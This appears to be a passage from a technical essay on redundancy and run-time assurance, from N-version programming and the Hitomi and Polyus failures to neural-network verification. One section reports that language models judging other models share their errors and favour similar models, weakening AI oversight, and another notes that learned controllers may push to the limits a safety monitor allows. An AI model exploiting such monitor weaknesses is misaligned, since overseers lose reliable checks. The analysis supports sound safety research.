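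The programs were very good. Six never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and even the worst failed on fewer than one input in a hundred. But they failed together far too often. If program $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, and the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same input is

$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j).$$

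The first product is the chance that no program fails, and the sum is the chance that exactly one does. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson observed, the formula gives about 127 shared failures in a million tests. They counted 1,255. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together.

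Programs failed together even when their programmers worked far apart. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two times expected from their separate failure rates.

### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, and about half of them involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its numbers, and near zero degrees the cosine changes so slowly that two different angles can have the same rounded cosine. More than one student mishandled three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two are in the same direction or in opposite directions, so the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times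 and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed.

Some of the faults found in only one program were more ordinary slips, such as typing `y[i]` where the formula needed `y[j]`. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may catch such slips more easily, so the faults that remain are misunderstandings that many people share.

They attributed the shared mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier team found ambiguities in it. In a questionnaire, the students also gave "surprisingly similar" answers about which parts were hardest. So people working separately can make the same mistakes even when the specification is sound.

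Extra versions were still useful. According to the published counts, an average program failed 702 times in the million tests, while an average group of three, voting by majority, would have failed about 37 times. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, also describe a roughly tenfold improvement on average, but they warn that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An engineer who commissions three versions may therefore get a group that is much worse than the average.

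### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students repeatedly criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

Avizienis argued that the students had worked casually and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. He pointed to a UCLA study in which teams wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults they removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that their own programs had failed less often than any UCLA programs with published failure rates, and that the six-language study had not tested independence. It counted identical faults, but two programs can fail on the same input because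 of different faults. This had happened in their own experiment, sometimes with faults in unrelated parts of the code.

The critics also thought the problem was too small to allow much variety, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was long because it told programmers which algorithms to use, leaving them less room to differ. This seems a good answer on variety, but a program of a few hundred lines still can't show how failures arise between the parts of a large system.

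Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. He argued that if two of three programs fail but give different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and at least does not issue a wrong command. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has failed too. Which view is better depends on whether the system can stop safely, as a train can but an aircraft in flight cannot. On Swedish railways near Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement turned the lights red.

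The best answer to the critics came from a larger experiment led by NASA, in which programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions using a method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, 921,000 tests again ruled out independence. Single versions failed on 0.6 per cent of inputs and voting groups of three on 0.02 per cent, so voting again helped a great deal. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and one of his critics, John Kelly, published the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991).

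The objection that the programmers were students is harder to dismiss. Of the 27 programmers in the first experiment, 21 had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson mentioned that an Irvine programmer with more than ten years' experience and a Virginia student with none wrote programs that failed on the same inputs, but this is only one pair. They also thought professionals' mistakes might be less random than students', so their programs might fail together more often. Neither experiment can settle whether professionals would have produced different results.

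### Why working apart is not enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical reason to expect shared failures. Let $t(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input $x$. If two programmers work with no contact at all, both versions fail on that input with probability $t(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, this becomes

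$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[t^2] = (E[t])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t).$$

$E[t]$ is the average failure rate of one version, so two versions that failed independently would fail together at a rate of $(E[t])^2$. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it is positive unless all inputs are equally hard. In any realistic problem, then, programmers who never meet will still write programs that fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail as well.

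The size of this effect depends on how the failures are spread. In each row of this table, an average version fails 1 per cent of the time.

| Where versions fail | Variance of $t$ | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of versions fail on every input | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% of versions fail on a tenth of inputs, none elsewhere | 0.0009 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All versions fail on 1% of inputs, none elsewhere | 0.0099 | 1 in 100 |

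In the last row, the second version adds nothing. Testing either version alone would not distinguish these cases, because each version fails 1 per cent of the time in all of them.

Even mild variation in difficulty between inputs matters when the required failure rate is very low. Eckhardt and Lee made up an example in which an average version failed twice in 10,000 runs and no input made more than a tenth of versions fail. A designer who assumed that versions failed independently would order five to bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but would need 17.

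Voting can also make failure more likely. On an input that 60 per cent of programmers get wrong, a single version fails 60 per cent of the time, but a majority vote of three versions fails about 65 per cent of the time, because at least two of them usually make the same mistake.

Nobody can measure $t(x)$ on a new project without commissioning many versions of the same program. The model also describes averages, so a particular pair of versions may do better or worse. It is a good reason not to multiply two failure rates together, but it does not provide the number that should replace the product.

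### Choosing a different method

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the argument to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, $t_A$ or $t_B$, and the chance that both versions fail is

$$E[t_A t_B] = E[t_A]\,E[t_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(t_A, t_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. Suppose half of a spacecraft's commands involve turning. Programs written by method A fail on 2 per cent of turning commands and no others, while programs written by method B fail on 2 per cent of the other commands and never on turns. Each program fails on 1 per cent of commands overall, but a program from A and a program from B never fail together, which is better than if their failures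 were independent. Two programs written by method A would both fail on one command in 5,000.

Such a neat division is unlikely in practice, and Littlewood and colleagues think the covariance will usually be positive. Even so, two different methods should do better on average than one method used twice, provided that the methods are equally reliable and the system fails only when both versions do. If the second method is much worse, its extra failures can outweigh the benefit. When three versions vote, using different methods does not always help.

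Keeping teams apart can also restrict conversations that help to catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing decided against different software versions for its 777 airliner because this would have limited communication between the software engineers and the system engineers. Lutz's study of Voyager and Galileo gives Boeing's argument considerable support, because it traced many safety-related errors to requirements and interfaces.

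### A complex channel with a simple one

A designer can avoid much of the difficulty by making one of the two systems so simple that it may have no dangerous faults. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, drawing on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and there is also a much simpler hard-wired system. Either can shut down the reactor.

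Let $p_A$ be the probability that the complex channel fails when an emergency calls on it. Let $p_B$ be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one emergency in which it would fail. The reactor is in danger only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. They then get

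$$P(\text{system fails}) \leq p_A \times p_B.$$

The two probabilities can be multiplied here, unlike those for two ordinary programs, because $p_B$ is the chance that the simple channel contains a fault at all, which is the same in every emergency. A hard emergency makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but it cannot put a fault in the simple one. If the complex channel fails in 1 of every 1,000 emergencies and the simple channel has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault, the chance that the system fails in an emergency is at most 1 in 100,000.

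The argument assumes that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are known. In practice they are judgments, and the same doubt can affect both. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail a test may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so trust the simple channel less too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability $C$ that something common to the two channels makes both fail, which changes the bound to $C + (1-C)\,p_A p_B$. With their cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for $C$, the bound is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both channels until $p_A$ and $p_B$ were each 1 in 10,000 would lower it only to about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from $C$.

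Littlewood and Rushby give the example of an Airbus A340 flying over Europe in 2005, when two of its engines ran out of fuel although other tanks held plenty. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, with the "healthiest" one in charge, but a fault prevented that one from sending its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer suppressed its alarm unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby traced the loss of both the control and the alarm to a mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health.

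### AI models that check other AI models

N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical engineering, partly because $N$ versions cost about $N$ times as much as one. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have made programs much cheaper to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that people have begun experimenting with many versions again. Developers also use one language model to grade another's answers. Both practices raise the old question of whether the checks are independent.

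Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and about 14,000 questions, and the other had 349 models and about 12,000. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
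|---|---|---|
| Helm (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

This measure differs from Knight and Leveson's, which was how often two programs failed together, whether or not their wrong outputs matched. Both matter when one model marks another's work. Suppose the marker would also get wrong half of the questions the first model gets wrong. If its errors matched the first model's at the random rate of 33 per cent, it would approve about 17 per cent of the wrong answers. If they matched 60 per cent of the time, it would approve 30 per cent.

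Buying the second model from another company gives only limited protection against shared errors. After accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on HuggingFace. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

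They then used the strongest model from each company as a judge. The judges scored weaker models too high, especially those from their own company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The judges also scored stronger models too low, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as wrong.

Adding more models did not solve the problem in a simulated job market either. Each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. With the language models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may not all be error, but it shows that the models' rankings were far from independent.

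Random guessing is a weak baseline, because question-writers include tempting wrong answers, and even people who never met would choose the same ones more often than chance. If the official answer is mistaken, good models will agree on an "error" that is actually correct. This might explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but probably not why judges favoured models from their own company.

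*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter measure of similarity called CAPA, which adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probability each model gives to every possible answer, not only its final choice. It too found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. It also found that similarity affects how much a stronger model can gain from learning from a weaker one's answers, which is called weak-to-strong training. The two studies support each other, but less than wholly separate studies would, because both used HuggingFace's leaderboard data.

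The models that Kim and colleagues tested, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, are well behind those of late 2026, so the percentages may no longer hold. The trend across the tested models gives no reason to assume that better models will be more independent checkers. A developer could test this by planting errors, as could be done with human verifiers, and counting those that both models miss.

### Two bureaus and one set of diagrams

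On Polyus, NPO Elektropribor overlooked the link between the covers and the thrusters' power, and KB Salyut then missed it in Elektropribor's functional diagrams. One shared miss is weak evidence that the two bureaus' failures were dependent. Eckhardt and Lee remark about their own model that two heads in two tosses do not prove that a coin is biased. Similarly, if each bureau independently had an even chance of missing the link, both would have missed it a quarter of the time.

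The documents the two bureaus read are better evidence. If Elektropribor had left the link off its diagrams, anyone who relied on them was certain to miss it ($t = 1$), and ten more bureaus doing the same would have made no difference. If the link was there but hard to notice, adding readers would have helped only slowly. If nine readers in ten would have overlooked it, two working separately would both have missed it 81 per cent of the time, and five would all have missed it 59 per cent of the time.

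Complete diagrams would not have made the bureaus independent either, since Knight and Leveson's students shared mistakes that did not come from their specification. Engineers at both bureaus knew that the tag was meant to release the covers on Polyus, and they may well have stopped looking once they found that it did.

In Littlewood and Rushby's terms, the risk from the shared diagrams belonged to $C$, the part that a second channel does not reduce. A different method of checking, such as the skipped run on the Kharkov rig, would therefore have helped much more than another person reading the diagrams.

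## Run-time assurance: a simple monitor around a complex controller

Run-time assurance can save a vehicle from a fault that every review and test missed, but only if the monitor takes over in time. It is attractive for learned controllers because the monitor's designers don't have to understand how the controller reaches its decisions.

### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described an influential version of run-time assurance in 2001. In a dissertation from Sha's department, Crenshaw (2008) explains that the design, called Simplex, switches between a high-performance controller, which does not have to be verified however complex it is, and a simple, high-assurance backup that engineers have verified.

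Sha illustrated the idea with a fast sorting program that might contain errors. A short check tests whether its output is in order and contains the same items as the original list. If the check fails, a slower program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list, so the final result is always right even if the fast program is faulty.

Foo's slides, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, give the main conclusion of Sha's paper, that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple core that can keep the critical functions going. Similar reasoning applies to the simple channel at Sizewell B, which might contain no dangerous faults.

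The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still recover the vehicle, because a thruster firing cannot be undone. A sorting program's output can be checked after the program finishes, since a badly sorted list does no harm until somebody uses it.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes one way of doing this. Many times a second, the monitor calculates where the complex controller's next command would take the vehicle. It passes the command on if the backup could keep the vehicle safe from there, and otherwise substitutes the backup's command. The monitor has to look ahead because a vehicle can still be within its limits when it is too late to keep it there. The paper's example is a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can't stop in time.

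### How much room the backup needs

The recoverable set contains every state from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits. It is easy to compute for a spacecraft that rotates about one axis and must not turn past a certain angle.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle left before the limit, $\omega$ the rate of turn towards it, and $a$ the greatest angular deceleration the thrusters can provide, which is their torque divided by the moment of inertia. At full braking, the spacecraft stops in $\omega/a$ seconds. Its rate falls steadily from $\omega$ to zero, so the average is $\omega/2$, and it turns through $\omega^2/2a$ on the way. The backup can stop it in time only if

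$$\varphi \geq \frac{\omega^2}{2a}.$$

A spacecraft that is still, or turning away from the limit, is recoverable as long as it has not already passed it.

Suppose $a$ is 0.05 degrees per second squared, an invented figure that suits a vehicle like Polyus. With thrusters of that strength, the spacecraft could speed up for 20 seconds, coast at one degree per second for 160, and brake for another 20. It would complete a half-turn in 200 seconds, as the Polyus plan required.

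This spacecraft needs 10 degrees to stop from one degree per second, 40 from two degrees per second, and 90 from three. If half its thrusters fail, these angles double. If the thrusters lose power completely, $a$ is zero and the spacecraft cannot recover if it is turning towards the limit, however far away the limit is.

Delays also increase the room the backup needs. Suppose the monitor takes a second to react to a spacecraft turning at two degrees per second, and the complex controller accelerates towards the limit during that second. The backup then needs about 44 degrees instead of 40.

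Engineers can seldom write the recoverable set of a real vehicle as a short formula. Instead, they can compute a cautious approximation before the flight, or have the onboard computer simulate the backup manoeuvre from the present state and check whether it ends safely. Simulation works better for complicated vehicles and changing surroundings, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that long forecasts are more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the model.

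### Braking early instead of switching late

A Simplex switch is abrupt. Near the boundary it may flip back and forth between the two controllers, which can wear out actuators. Designers usually prevent this by letting the backup keep control until the vehicle is well clear of the boundary, but then the complex controller is out of use for longer.

A smoother alternative is to change each command as little as possible. Engineers first choose a function $h(x)$ of the vehicle's state $x$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter then prevents $h$ from falling too fast:

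$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr) \geq -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr).$$

Here $u$ is the command, $f(x)$ is how the state would change without a command, and $g(x)$ describes the command's effect. The gradient $\nabla h$ measures how $h$ responds to small changes in each part of the state, so the left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. On the right, $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$, so $h$ can fall quickly far inside the safe region but cannot fall at the edge.

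Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the complex controller's command. If the actuators can always deliver a command that satisfies the condition, $h$ is a control barrier function.

For the one-axis turn, a suitable choice is $h = \varphi - \omega^2/2a$, the angle left over after full braking. Let $u$ be the angular acceleration towards the limit, and let $\alpha(h) = kh$, where $k$ is a constant that sets how early the filter acts. While the spacecraft is turning towards the limit, the condition becomes

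$$u \leq a\left(\frac{kh}{\omega} - 1\right).$$

With the same thrusters, a rate of one degree per second and $k$ at 0.05 per second, a switch and a filter behave quite differently:

| Angle left | $h$ | Simplex switch | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 40° | Allows any command | Allows any command |
| 30° | 20° | Allows any command | Allows coasting but no acceleration towards the limit |
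| 20° | 10° | Allows any command | Requires at least half braking |
| 10° | 0° | Requires full braking | Requires full braking |

The filter intervenes more gently but sooner. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both methods on a similar problem, the filters were slightly more cautious. A larger $k$ would make the filter intervene later and more suddenly.

$h$ must depend on the rate of turn, not only on the angle $\varphi$, because the thrusters change the rate directly and the angle only as a consequence. If $h=\varphi$, the condition does not contain $u$, and the filter has nothing to adjust.

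### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force has used a Simplex-style monitor since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, protects F-16 pilots who faint, lose their bearings or concentrate so hard on a target that they don't notice they are about to hit the ground. The pilot is the complex controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. The onboard computer predicts the path of this manoeuvre, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes over if the path comes too close to the ground.

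In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system doesn't act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

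The designers therefore needed to know how long the system could wait before starting a recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an alert pilot would not object to a recovery that began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so one count may be newer. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in separate crashes of this type in late 2014, when the Air Force had just begun installing the system. It was still in service in March 2026, when a technician in New Mexico was working on its components, according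 to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

This is better evidence than most safety measures produce, because Auto GCAS records every recovery and investigators can work out whether the aircraft would otherwise have hit the ground. The laboratory's other main figure, that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, needs more caution because it describes what the system should be able to do. A list of saves also does not show how often the system failed to act or acted needlessly.

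### Learned controllers inside a monitor

A neural network could take the pilot's place in this arrangement. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the monitor does not depend on how the complex controller works. Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the network grows, and engineers need not verify it again when developers retrain the network. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, a 2021 study, likewise presents the filter as a way to isolate a system's unverified components. ASTM, a standards organisation, has published a standard for such monitors on unmanned aircraft.

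Developers can also use a monitor during training, where it is often called a shield. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error, and some errors would wreck the machine it is learning to control. The shield replaces the network's dangerous commands.

The F-16's record is encouraging for learned controllers, but it does not apply to them directly. Pilots try to avoid the ground, so Auto GCAS seldom has to act. A network rewarded for speed may routinely fly as close to the limit as the monitor allows. Suppose a monitor fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A pilot who needs it once in a career runs very little risk, but if a network needs it 100 times a day, the monitor will fail about every 100 days.

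Training with a shield could make this worse. If the shield corrects every dangerous command and the network isn't penalised for issuing them, training won't teach the network to avoid them. Developers can penalise each correction during training, and treat corrections in service as a warning that the network is behaving badly. Hobbs and colleagues say that a monitor should add to confidence in the main controller but can't replace it.

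### Could a monitor have saved Polyus?

The simplest monitor for Polyus would have been a check before main engine ignition. It might have allowed ignition only if the spacecraft was within five degrees of the right attitude and turning at less than 0.1 degrees per second. A five-degree error would have wasted less than half a per cent of the burn. Polyus was still turning at roughly one degree per second when its engines were due to fire, so the monitor would have blocked ignition.

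On its own, this would have achieved almost nothing, because Polyus was on a path back to Earth and would have fallen into the Pacific at about the same time with its propellant unused.

Some spacecraft can safely do nothing. In one of Hobbs and colleagues' simulations, a small craft manoeuvres near another, and its backup steers it onto a path that stays clear of the other craft without further thrust, where it can wait for help. Polyus had no such path until it completed its first burn, so its monitor also needed a way to restore power to the thrusters.

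| What the monitor checks | When it could detect trouble | What has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Power to the thruster amplifiers | 568 seconds, as the power goes off | Reconnect the amplifiers |
| Whether braking slows the turn | About 700 seconds | Find the cause, then reconnect the amplifiers |
| Attitude and rate before ignition | 925 seconds | Hold the burn, reconnect the amplifiers, then turn back |

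The deadline for reconnecting the power depends on how fast the spacecraft was turning and how hard its thrusters could brake. With the figures used for the one-axis turn, and leaving out the roll, Polyus should have started braking at 691 seconds. Every second after that, it turned another degree too far, and turning back at the same speed would have taken another second. To be still and facing the right way at 925 seconds, it needed thruster power by about 790 seconds, about 220 seconds after losing it.

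A gate would have relaxed this deadline. By a rough estimate, firing the engines five minutes late would have left the low point of the new orbit only about 10 km below the planned 155 km. Polyus could then have regained thruster power as late as about 940 seconds and still had time to turn back. The timing program would also have had to wait, but the real one kept running.

The recovery command also needed a route around the logic unit that was blocking the thrusters, or the unit might have blocked the command too. Because the block probably protected half-open solar panels, a monitor that restored power whenever it was missing could have caused damage later in the flight. A safer rule would have been to reconnect the amplifiers if the panels were still folded and the spacecraft was either turning or about to fire its main engines.

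Ground controllers could hardly have done all this in four minutes, but an automatic system could in principle have recovered the spacecraft. Its designers would have needed to know only that a turning spacecraft needs its thrusters, even if they were unaware of the forgotten connection.

### Hitomi's fallback

Hitomi, a 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray astronomy satellite, did have an automatic fallback, which destroyed it. It launched on 17 February 2016 and broke up on 26 March. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from the Japanese space agency JAXA, uses telemetry and simulations to reconstruct the failure.

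Hitomi measured its rate of turn with gyroscopes, which have a slight constant error. Its software estimated this error by comparing the gyroscope readings with those from a star tracker, a camera that determines the spacecraft's orientation from the positions of stars. After each large turn, the software restarted the estimate, which jumped to a high value and then settled as star tracker readings came in.

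At about 04:10 Japanese time on 26 March, the star tracker lost its lock just after the restart. The estimate stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour, so the software calculated that the satellite was turning when it was still. The reaction wheels (heavy wheels that turn a spacecraft by changing their own speed) tried to counter this nonexistent rotation and set the satellite turning.

The star tracker was working again within a few minutes, but by then its measured attitude differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. An error growing at 21.7 degrees per hour reaches one degree in less than three minutes. The designers had programmed the software to keep its own estimate in such a case, because star trackers sometimes give stray readings. So it rejected the correct measurements for the next six hours.

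Hitomi also had a Sun sensor that could have exposed the error, since the solar panels were slowly turning away from the Sun. The designers had left it out of the fault detection to avoid needless interruptions to observing, because it was accurate only within 20 degrees of the Sun and the satellite could point up to 30 degrees away in normal use. The fault detection instead used the control software's own attitude estimate, so the monitor relied on the same wrong estimate as the controller.

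JAXA concluded that an independent Sun sensor with a wider view would have triggered a milder fallback, which used the reaction wheels and reset the faulty estimate. At 22 degrees per hour, the satellite would have passed the 30-degree limit in under three hours, long before the actual fallback began. Ground stations also received signs of trouble, including low power and odd temperatures, during three passes that morning, but nobody acted on them in time.

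Meanwhile the wheels spun faster until, shortly after 10:00, they reached their limit. The software then switched to a safe mode that used thrusters to stop the satellite's rotation and find the Sun, but some of the thruster settings had the wrong sign. In JAXA's simplified example, a command to turn one way made the thrusters push the other way, so each attempt to stop the rotation made it faster.

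Operators had sent those settings to the satellite on 28 February, after it extended a long boom that changed its balance. An operator at a support company had to change some negative numbers to positive ones before typing them in, but he was doing the job for the first time, had no manual, and did not know this. A colleague asked another operator to run a simulation without making clear that it was needed to verify the new settings, and nobody did the check. JAXA did not do a final check either. The mistake stayed hidden for 27 days because the satellite did not need to use that mode.

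The original fault had rotated Hitomi once every 16 hours. The solar panels could withstand rotation around the same axis at about 150 degrees per second, more than 20,000 times as fast. Roughly half an hour after safe mode began, both panels and the boom had probably broken off.

Hitomi's earlier faults might still have drained its batteries and ended the mission, but they left hours to save it, and the protective layer removed that time. Simplex depends on the backup being more trustworthy than the controller it replaces. Hitomi's backup became less trustworthy than its main controller when new settings were uploaded without being checked. Engineers therefore have to verify the backup separately, including its settings, and repeat the check whenever those settings change. Running the new settings in the support company's existing simulator would very likely have revealed the problem. JAXA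 later required such a test for any settings not verified before launch, and made independent verification mandatory for these projects.

The backup also needs a check while it is running. Such a check could have stopped Hitomi's thrusters when firing them to slow the rotation made it faster. The satellite might then have stayed in one piece until controllers could send corrected settings.

### Naming and measuring the danger

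A monitor can enforce a stated limit only if the limit can be measured. For Auto GCAS the limit is the ground, which hardly moves and which engineers have mapped. Even a perfect terrain map would not help it avoid another aircraft, so the Air Force developed a separate system for that, with nine escape manoeuvres instead of one.

Limits can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, one design described by Hobbs and colleagues avoids the ground first and may let the aircraft cross the boundary. That order is clearly right here, but the designers had to decide it beforehand.

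Engineers are more likely to define the right limit if they base it on the vehicle's behaviour rather than on possible causes of failure. Before Polyus flew, many people could have written the rule "do not fire the main engines while the spacecraft is tumbling", even though few would have foreseen that the tag for the covers could cut thruster power. Such a limit covers faults that nobody has imagined, though it usually detects them later than a direct measurement of the failed part would.

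Measurement can fail even when the limit is clear. Hitomi's designers knew that its panels had to face the Sun, but they relied on a calculated angle that was wrong. Nobody could even write the function $h$ that a filter would need for a program that picks music for a relaxed evening.

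## ACAS Xu and InnoCube: learned controllers with written requirements

Collision avoidance requires two aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart. Because this limit is easy to write down, collision avoidance is a good test of how much engineers can check when the controller is a neural network.

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for drones. Once a second, it receives the position and speed of a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and issues one of five advisories. Four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). The fifth, "clear of conflict", leaves the drone on its course.

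The designers first built the system as a table of how good each advisory would be in each situation, computed in advance so that the drone only had to look up the answer. The table took up more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than 3 MB. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 of these networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network takes in a distance, two angles and two speeds and gives every advisory a score, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

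Each network contains about 13,300 adjustable numbers, too many for engineers to review one by one. But they can compare the network with the table and write requirements such as "never issue 'clear of conflict' when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) warns that anyone who could define correctness this exactly would probably not need a network. ACAS Xu is an exception because its engineers already knew what they wanted and used networks to save memory.

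### Proving a requirement for every input

Developers had tested collision-avoidance logic of this kind in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Each simulation covers only the inputs that occur in it, and a network can behave differently on inputs between the tested ones. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered a whole region of inputs, such as every intruder within a given range of distances, angles and speeds.

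Each unit in the networks multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the total is positive, the unit is on and passes the total along; otherwise it is off and passes along zero. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method called simplex can determine whether any input in the region breaks the requirement. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of on and off.

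A network of two units is small enough to check by hand. Katz and colleagues use one with a single input $x$ and the output

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ is between −1 and 1. To prove it, look for a violation in each case:

| First unit | Second unit | Possible inputs | Output | Can it exceed 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | No |
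| Off | On | −1 to 0 | $-x$ | No |
| On | On | Only 0 | 0 | No |
| Off | Off | Only 0 | 0 | No |

The four cases cover every input in the range, so the requirement holds for all of them, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. (Katz and colleagues write that this network's output always equals its input. With the weights in their equations, that is true only when the input is not negative.)

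Their method, Reluplex, avoids working through most of the cases. It temporarily allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then repairs them. For example, to find an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output of at least 0.5, it sets the output to 0.5, raises the first unit's output to match, then raises that unit's input, and finally sets the network's input to 0.5. The second unit now receives −0.5 and stays off, so all the values are consistent and the search ends without splitting into cases. Reluplex considers a unit's on and off cases separately only after five repairs have failed to make it consistent. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the rest.

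This makes the search practical but not always quick. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method solves such problems quickly in every case.

### Ten requirements in 2017

Before Reluplex, the dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues tested ten requirements on the much larger ACAS Xu networks. These seven show the range of results:

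| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower intruder keeps the score for "clear of conflict" below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the network never issues "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
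| With a near intruder approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises another weak left turn or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

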